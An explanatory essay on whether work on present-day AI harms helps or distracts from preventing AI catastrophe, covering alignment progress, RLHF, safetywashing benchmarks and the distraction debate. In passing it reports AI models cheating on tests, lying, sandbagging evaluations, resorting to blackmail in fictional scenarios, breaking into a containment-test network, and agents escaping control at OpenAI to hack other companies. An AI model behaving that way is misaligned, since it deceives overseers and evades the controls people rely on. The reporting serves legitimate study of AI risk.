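The best reply is that capability has grown in steps small enough for people to correct their mistakes as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher interviewed for Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be OK. He doesn't expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government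 research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Some evidence suggests that developers are correcting models' bad behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, behaved worryingly, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheating on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 lying a lot. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* (2026) reports that an automated audit found models then became substantially more aligned over 2025. It credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, though not xAI. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably outgrown reliable human supervision, a point at which progress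 might have stalled.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks stated the disagreement in a way that makes it easier to see what would settle it. At each level of AI capability there is some chance of a catastrophe that people can't recover from, and work on weaker systems beforehand can change that chance. If the chances at successive levels are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, each given that humanity got through the levels before, humanity gets through all of them with probability

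(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four early levels with a 2% chance of catastrophe each and a last level with an 80% chance. Humanity has an 18% chance of surviving all five. If present-day work halves the risk at only the four early levels, that chance rises to 19%. If it halves the risk at only the last level, the chance rises to 55%. Marks expects preparation on weaker systems to raise the chance of survival substantially, while Yudkowsky expects very little of it to help at the last level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this is a disagreement about quantities, and that those quantities can't be worked out from analogies with space probes.

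Nobody has much evidence about how well today's alignment methods will work on superhuman models. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once they are.

The events of 2026 also give support to both sides. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. People survived these failures and could study them, as the optimists would expect. But OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that things had been much worse than its first announcements implied. Such a delay removes the benefit of moving in small steps, because the people who could correct a mistake don't know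 about it.

Today's fixes also don't help if the later danger arrives too quickly. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that events have vindicated Paul Christiano's old prediction of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky expected. Yet Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that in November Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

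The one-attempt argument is strongest against fixes that depend on the model behaving well, since a model might do so only while it is weak. It is weaker against a barrier that works regardless of the model's goals, such as keeping it on a computer with no network connection, though a much smarter system might be able to get past that too.

### Known and unknown faults

Suppose attackers can get a website's customer list by typing a database command into its search box. A programmer could block the words the attackers used, which would stop that attack but probably not the next one. Rewriting the site so that the database never treats anything typed into the box as a command would also stop versions of the attack that nobody has thought of yet. People with what security engineers call the security mindset look for this second kind of fix. They assume that a clever opponent will find any hole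 that is left, including ones they can't think of themselves.

In much of the work on today's chatbots, testers find a request that produces a harmful answer, and developers train the model to refuse requests like it. Pessimists object that a superintelligence would be far better than any tester at finding the remaining faults, so a long list of repaired ones is weak evidence that it couldn't find another.

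Yudkowsky's account of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929, fits this view well. The forts had air conditioning and underground railways to protect their supplies, and they would have easily beaten the attacks of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They calculated that an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away.

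But Yudkowsky also mentions that some French war games had suggested Germany might come that way, and that France ignored them. A war game is a form of security testing in which people play the enemy and look for a way in. The example therefore also supports running such tests and acting on the results.

In 2016 comments that MIRI published, Andrew Critch called for more of the security mindset in machine learning. Critch thought that lawmakers and security professionals acquire it naturally, because intelligent people keep finding loopholes in their work. Machine learning had advanced by building something and seeing what happened, which was often faster than predicting the result. Critch didn't want anyone to approach superintelligence that way, and asked for work to begin on a theory that could predict how such a machine would behave before anyone switched it on, even for testing. This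 argument supports both readings. It implies that present-day security work is the best available training in how to think about the problem, but also that someone with that training would find present-day methods inadequate.

In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network every time despite the security review. Good security habits did not make the network secure, but they did lead the institute to test it and discover the failure before anyone relied on a similar design to contain a model. The institute can now try again, whereas the designers of a containment system for a superintelligence could not if theirs failed.

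### Making AI safe enough to sell

Some fixes make AI more useful, so companies sell more of it and spend more on the next model. If a later model is the dangerous one, the fix has made it arrive sooner. This is how *t*, the value of an hour of work on today's problems for reducing catastrophic risk, could be negative.

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares argued that many people can share some alignment work, but other work has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Soares considered the sequential work to be the bottleneck. If so, a company that uses up two years can't make up for the lost time by hiring more safety researchers at the end.

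The longest-running dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot training method that grew out of 2017 experiments by Christiano, Amodei and others. Developers train a scoring model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Ngo argues that researchers who developed RLHF as alignment work ended up removing one of the main obstacles to selling language models. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT's use of RLHF and much of its code came from a project that some researchers had joined because they thought it would make models more honest. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said of the company's early chatbot Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

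Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He mainly argued that researchers can't study the hard problems of alignment properly until somebody has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. Building it also gave people experience in turning alignment ideas into working systems, experience he thinks is missing when Yudkowsky dismisses plans as too complicated. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

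In the comments, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate the harm. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited RLHF with most of that. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. He believed ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

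Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that the extra money would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion would go more directly to advanced AI than most investment does, and so have three to five times the effect. That would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten.

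These are guesses. Whether the research was worth ten weeks depends on how much useful knowledge it produced and how much safer it made later systems. Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that it had apparently built without RLHF. Sydney was so aggressive towards users that Habryka considered it commercially unviable, which suggests that RLHF did matter. But this is only one case, and the commenters were partly guessing about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

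Christiano also said that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter replied that the benefits would then have come anyway too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way still matters. This is a fair answer, but it means that developing RLHF sooner could also have done harm. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects more generally that a merely plausible argument isn't enough reason to advance AI capabilities. Ngo adds that the "other people" were often alignment researchers at rival companies making the same excuse. Even so, Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and objects mainly to researchers who produce the opposite of what they say they want.

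In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that leading AI developers now work in several countries. Gleave argues that everyone is only as safe as the least safe model, so researchers need safety techniques good enough to give a company a competitive advantage. Otherwise the least careful developers won't adopt them. Gleave therefore sees a benefit in the commercial value that worries Soares.

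Some kinds of security and privacy work accelerate AI much more than others. A reliable way to stop attackers from hijacking AI agents would probably increase sales, because it would remove one of the main reasons not to give an agent access to a company's email and bank accounts, while protecting model weights from theft doesn't make a model more useful to customers. The acceleration argument is therefore a reason to choose more carefully which present-day problems to work on, and it is strongest against the fixes that customers are waiting for.

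### False reassurance

Even a fix that doesn't speed anything up could do harm by making people think AI is getting safer when it isn't. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They defined safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. This score is the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation near 100% means that more capable models nearly always look safer, and a negative one means that they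 tend to look less safe.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Coping with questions chosen because they fooled older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answer people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
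| Treating groups of people alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that would help with cyberattacks (WMDP) | −86.0% |

For comparison, the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

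This can happen with measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one scores much better. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation with accuracy in chat models fell from 95.5% to 20.1%.

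The study is awkward for MIRI too. Ren and colleagues concluded that alignment theory was "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, because its arguments were so bad at predicting which benchmarks would measure something distinct from capability.

A good reply to the safetywashing charge is that if a safety score rises with capability and measures something worth having, then more capable models do have more of it. That is welcome news, and a reason for researchers to work on something else. Ren and colleagues agree, but they object to treating such a score as a sign that AI as a whole is becoming safer when the same models are learning more about how to carry out a cyberattack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar comparison. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 by any ordinary test, but people may judge it less safe because it could help someone design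 a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

The models in the study are now old, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that major labs still often present benchmark results as signs of safety progress when they release a model. It also warns that a model may underperform in a test to hide what it can do, which would make the results even less reassuring.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four AI agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results on it. Another benchmark scores models by how little of a harmful task they complete. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that came last at recognising harmless behaviour, scored as the safest of 18 models on that test. A model can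 do well on such a test by being too weak to finish the task, which is as misleading as safetywashing but in the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. They warn against relying on small samples. Among the first seven models they tested, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

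Researchers can improve safety separately from capability if they try to. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, notes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had raised models' safety scores without reducing their capability. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Ren and colleagues had asked for this. But it also renews the worry about acceleration, because Ngo thinks making AI better at alignment research is very similar to making it better at capabilities research.

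These studies show that a regulator or customer who relied on a single safety score could easily be misled. None of them measured whether anyone was falsely reassured, so they don't show how often that has happened or whether it has led a company to release something dangerous.

### What "safety" came to mean

The word "safety" has become a source of confusion. Ngo thinks the term "AI safety" is now mainly useful as the name of a social circle. Ngo's chief example is Anthropic's early work on making chatbots "harmless", including a paper that listed six kinds of harm. Ngo classes three of them, including social bias and offensive text, as ideological, and two more, disinformation and falsehoods, as common pretexts for censorship. Ngo regards only the sixth, the privacy problem of leaking personal information from training data, as clearly non-partisan. At OpenAI, similar work began with attempts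 to stop people from using GPT-2 to write pornography. Ngo suggests "brand safety" as a less charitable name for all this work.

Ren and colleagues proposed reserving the term "safety" for research goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Most of the bias benchmarks they tested had low correlations with capability, so bias would still count as safety, while several tests that researchers use for supervising stronger AI would not. That wouldn't satisfy Ngo. Anyone who wants the word to refer only to catastrophes has to define it by the size of the harm. Yudkowsky has tried calling the original concern "notkilleveryoneism" to distinguish it from work such as content moderation.

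Some people who worry about extinction think the confusion has lost them support. They say that the Trump administration and many members of Congress now react badly to the word "safety" because they associate it with campaigns over bias and speech, but that the same officials are often willing to discuss losing control of AI once someone explains it. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and some of those officials might have opposed new rules for AI companies whatever the rules were called.

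## The dispute over whether the two concerns compete

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. The strongest version doesn't assume that anyone is lying, only that politicians, journalists and researchers can deal with a limited number of problems at once. A machine that could end humanity makes a better story than a hospital that leaked its patients' records, and it flatters AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. If regulators focus on extinction for these reasons, the patients get less help, even though they can be identified and the harm to them is known.

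In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe how a focus on superintelligence could draw attention away from other concerns, including cybersecurity and privacy. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. They add that rules aimed at superintelligence might also interfere with other rules. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly could make it harder to see how AI systems work, or to stop a few companies from dominating the market.

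Richards and colleagues objected to making existential risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they did not want research on it to stop. Hundreds of researchers and executives had called for that priority in May, in a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The objection came partly from inside the industry, since one of its four authors was a vice president at Google.

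### From 2023 to 2026

That statement, and the call for a pause two months earlier, provoked most of the criticism in 2023. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted people to recognise when science fiction was being presented as science and to focus on today's problems. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected other reactions. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted people to spend their time on privacy, bias and environmental effects, because these were actually happening. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, pointed out that research funding is limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, suspected that the statement was an attempt to slow down or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

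In June an editorial in *Nature* argued, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, that the doomsday story encouraged countries to race one another, helped tech firms attract investment, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Within days the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were among those urging a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and other effects of AI. Lennard's main point, though, was that talk of extinction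 is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe.

The science writer Philip Ball made the same complaint that month in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate, and that journalists had hardly asked whether the people who build AI are good judges of how it will affect the world. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, one of the 2023 critics, called the warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture", according to Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the rules it wants from the people meant to control it.

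Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was milder. He told Axios that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but he fears they will then be unable to talk about anything else, such as how to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

The claims about motives are the weakest part of the dispute. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was already discussing the danger in 2013, when he had no job in tech and Anthropic did not yet exist.

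This is good evidence that Amodei means it, but a sincere warning can still distract people. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that many insiders believe what they say, but thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September scare. That doesn't fit Marcus's theory very well, although a few days of share prices are weak evidence about a decade of investment.

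AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, takes a more moderate position. Writing for the group in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this no longer holds when people rank extinction above every present harm on principle. By that reasoning, if the number of possible future people is practically infinite, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs anything that affects only people alive now, including violations of their rights.

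That is a fair objection to one way of reasoning, but worry about extinction doesn't depend on that reasoning. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues would reply that the 1% is a personal judgement and not a measurement. That may be true, but then the disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is.

They also describe something like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and nobody can respond properly to an existential threat. They admit that it would take empirical research to show whether the complicated causal chain leads people to neglect risks like this.

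### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today.
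3. Therefore, it distracts people from those harms.

They asked whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both concerns |
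| Executives dominate and argue for self-regulation | Partly; academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not; executives in other industries have done the same | Possibly |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

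The last row has the clearest evidence. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. On the second row, Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in industries such as tobacco usually played down the risks of their products, which makes it harder to explain warnings of extinction as ordinary lobbying.

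Later events have weakened the third row the most. Its evidence that companies worry more about immediate damage to their brands was Google, whose chief executive was publicly apologetic about biased pictures from its image generator. Since then, several chief executives have called for a slowdown in the same week. Calling for a slowdown would still be a strange way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to ask for more.

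On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that one concern can gain attention without the other losing any. They concede that there could be some distraction in practice, but they don't think anyone has shown it to be significant.

None of the four effects in their reconstruction is quite what Richards and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about finite attention. Worry about extinction could make the public forget about privacy even if no company attracted more money and no executive gave an interview. Rejecting the first premise entirely does not answer that version of the argument.

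### The reverse complaint

Some people who worry about extinction claim the reverse, that present concerns crowd out attention to catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky has complained about "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailing the original effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that if either side is prejudicing people against the other, it is the AI ethics campaigners, because of what politicians now associate with the word "safety".

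Others who want to halt AI development argue more specifically that someone who thinks the real problem with AI is, say, bias will look for a way to build AI that isn't biased. They say this takes talented people and money away from alignment, and may end with companies building more powerful systems with everyone's approval.

Each side assumes that its own remedy has the wider benefits. Richards and colleagues wrote that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks, and that "the converse is not true". People who favour a halt say that it would also give society time to deal with job losses and surveillance, whereas fixing those problems does nothing to make a superintelligence safe. But a halt to new training wouldn't secure a model that is already leaking its users' data, and a privacy law wouldn't necessarily affect a laboratory that never sells its most dangerous model.

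There isn't much evidence for the reverse claim, that attention to present problems such as privacy reduces concern about extinction. Brookings, a US think tank, observed in 2025 that policymakers were inclined to dismiss concerns about existential risk as overblown, but officials who think that would neglect the risk whether or not anyone raised privacy concerns. Evidence against the distraction argument doesn't settle the matter either, because people who still worry about privacy after hearing about extinction might lose interest in extinction after hearing enough about privacy.

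### Complements and substitutes

Others think that work on either concern helps with the other. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

Scott Alexander had already asked when worries compete at all. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu had dismissed long-term fears about AI in favour of near-term ones, and some of Alexander's readers defended this on the ground that public interest is limited. Alexander replied in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* by inventing similar arguments about other subjects:

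- Instead of police brutality, people should worry about police faking evidence.
- Instead of Republican obstruction in Congress, they should worry about new variants of COVID in poor countries.
- Instead of nuclear war, they should worry about smaller wars going on now, such as the one in Ethiopia.
- Instead of preparing for pandemics, they should worry about people dying of pneumonia today.
- Instead of drug companies that lobby the government to ignore their abuses, they should worry about fossil fuel companies that do the same.
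- Instead of racism against Black Americans, they should worry about racism against Uighurs in China.

Alexander had never heard anyone say such things, and thought they all sounded wrong. The police example sounds wrong because anyone who hears about faked evidence becomes readier to believe that the police also beat people up. Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink. With substitutes, such as tea and coffee, having more of one makes people want less of the other.

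Concerns about Congress and COVID are neither substitutes nor complements. They compete for newspaper space only in the sense that vineyards and space programmes compete for workers. The nuclear war and pandemic examples are the closest to AI, because each pairs a huge, uncertain danger with a smaller, existing one. Even in those cases, people don't treat the two as competing concerns. Alexander joked that near-term and long-term worries about AI must be the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

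In the inequality from the first section, present-day work helps when *t* + *c* is greater than *d*, the direct work it displaces. If the two concerns are complements, present-day work brings more people to the direct work, so *d* is negative. Present-day work would then help even if none of its methods transferred (*t* = 0) and it built no capacity (*c* = 0).

The examples are persuasive, but politeness partly determines what people will say openly. Alexander suggests that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes, which fails when one of them thinks the other's cause is worthless. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction sees no harm in defunding research on it. Some environmentalists also complain that climate change takes attention that habitat loss and overfishing deserve. So although people rarely argue that one cause distracts from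 another, causes may compete more often than people say they do.

### When the budget is fixed

Alexander did find one real case of the same argument, an article saying that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. The argument makes sense if a charity or government agency has a fixed sum for disability, because whatever it spends on cures is no longer available for support.

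Suppose a foundation spends 80% of its $10 million AI budget, or $8 million, on present-day problems. If it starts to worry about superintelligence and cuts that share to 50%, present-day work loses $3 million. But if the same worry also persuades the foundation's donors to double the budget, present-day work gets $10 million, a gain of $2 million. People who look only at shares would see a distraction in both cases. With the doubled budget, present-day work loses money only if its share falls below 40%.

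In 2021 Alexander thought that work on current AI problems and work on long-term ones did not compete for a fixed budget. The money for long-term work came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. If the fund gave up on AI, he argued, it would probably spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, not on algorithmic bias, so critics who hoped to redirect the money would be disappointed.

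The two concerns are more likely to compete for money now that governments fund work on both. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists fund to keep future AI systems under control. A minister with a single AI budget can move money between that project and a privacy regulator, which Musk would never do. Parliamentary time is also fixed, so the two can compete for that as well.

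Mowshowitz agrees that anyone with a limited pool of resources to spend on reducing harm has to choose. He thinks people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false, but he allows for several other exceptions:

- In a political argument, opponents may pick the weakest of someone's five concerns, attack it, and ignore the other four. Adding a concern can then weaken the whole case.
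- Some fixes work now but wouldn't scale. Having a person check every action an AI system takes, for example, might protect today's customers and be hopeless for a system that takes millions of actions a minute.
- The remedies for two different dangers can conflict. Putting powerful AI under the control of one company or government might make it easier to keep safe, but it would also concentrate power.

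The last exception is the hardest to overcome, because more money or public interest doesn't help. Mowshowitz had in mind conflicts between large-scale risks, and mostly sees no such conflict between those and everyday harms. But Richards and colleagues' example of open models is such a conflict, because a government can't both restrict the release of model weights and let everyone inspect them, however concerned it is about both problems.

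Arvind Narayanan was once on the other side of this dispute from Mowshowitz. In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Two years later, commenting on a survey experiment about the distraction argument, Narayanan wrote that he wanted "to explicitly admit that I was wrong". He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper on the experiment came out.

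He distinguished a worry about individual opinions, which the experiment had tested, from one about the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither worry had come true. Since Biden's 2023 order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

This admission carries some weight because it went against his own side and he still did not think a machine takeover was likely. But it is one person's reading of about two years of policy, and he made it before the warnings became much louder in September 2026. Mollick's later concern is whether there is a point at which people stop talking about anything else.

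### How small a risk deserves attention

If the concerns compete to some extent, people need to know how likely a catastrophe has to be before it deserves some attention. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that the cold could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. NASA officials were "appalled" by the advice to delay the launch, and the engineers' own managers then overruled it. NASA's management had aimed to keep the chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000, while the engineers Richard Feynman later surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

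An AI catastrophe could kill 8 billion people instead of seven, so Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. Price offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might wipe out humanity.

The comparison with aviation is inexact because the aviation figure is per flight, with more than 36 million flights a year, and it isn't clear what would count as one flight in AI. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this. A single 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 800 expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify a safety investigation. At 1 in 10,000, it is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths.

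Richards and colleagues had compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so preventing extinction would always come first. They pointed out that people don't live like this. Governments spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike, for example, even though one could wipe out humanity. Price answers this type of objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Price's own calculation also doesn't depend on an infinite loss.

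Price also argues that people who want to set aside a possible danger from AI need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because ignoring a real danger would be the worse mistake. Criminal trials similarly place the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price criticises *Nature* for dismissing the warnings as "fearmongering" when its editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain.

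None of this shows how much attention existential risk should get. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on unlikely extinctions is worthwhile, and Price wants AI governance to deal with both kinds of risk. A government could satisfy Price's rule whether it gave 2% or 60% of its AI budget to existential risk.

### Cooperation without agreement

People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using such agreements for AI. They suit cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

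One example from Stix and Maas is a norm that researchers should consider how others might misuse their work before publishing it. Someone worried about present harms might want this because criminals could use a new language model to spread false information, while someone else might want it because they fear the open development of much more advanced AI. Both can support the norm while still thinking the other's reason is bad. Stix and Maas suggest that limits on manipulative technology could work the same way. One side worries about surveillance and companies that nudge their users, and the other about a generation that uses AI to fix its own values in place forever.

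Agreements like this can break suddenly. If a laboratory wants to withhold a method that is harmless today but might help a future superintelligence, the person who was worried about criminals has no reason to agree, and may want the method published so that others can check it. Stix and Maas admit that their agreements could be brittle in this way. Settling for one too early might also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which ends the argument without committing anyone to anything. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be specific enough to avoid this.

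Stix and Maas use historical cases to support their claim that cooperation is worthwhile. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. By contrast, a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their claim, so the cases don't test it.

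Something like an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policies for different reasons, may have been forming in the autumn of 2026. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in *Current Affairs*, objected to giving private companies so much power over the future because AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it leads to extinction.

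Sætra and Danaher want the two sides to discuss the risks themselves, and they think this requires separating two arguments that people usually have at once. One is about how likely and how bad a particular harm is. The other is about the politics of risk, such as who gains when people discuss extinction. Bryson's suspicion about the AI Act belongs to the second argument, and it could be correct without making extinction any less likely.

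For the first argument they recommend a common corporate risk management chart that places each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination by AI systems at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A chemical company can prepare both for a spill next week and for its whole business becoming unviable, and its board wouldn't consider one a distraction from the other. Putting a risk on the chart doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, because companies can tolerate a risk as well as reduce it, transfer it, or stop the activity that causes it. A critic of the 2023 statement could therefore accept that extinction belongs on the chart but argue for tolerating the risk for now because regulators' attention is scarce. The other side could dispute how scarce that attention is.

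The chart won't resolve where to place runaway AI, and some critics would refuse to fill it in because they consider the choice of which risks to measure already political. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru has linked the ideas of the existential-risk camp to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would ever try to agree on a chart, but they see a slim chance that the critics would join the other side in supporting a few specific measures, such as audits of algorithms or a ban on military uses of AI.

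## Whether security work carries over to more capable AI

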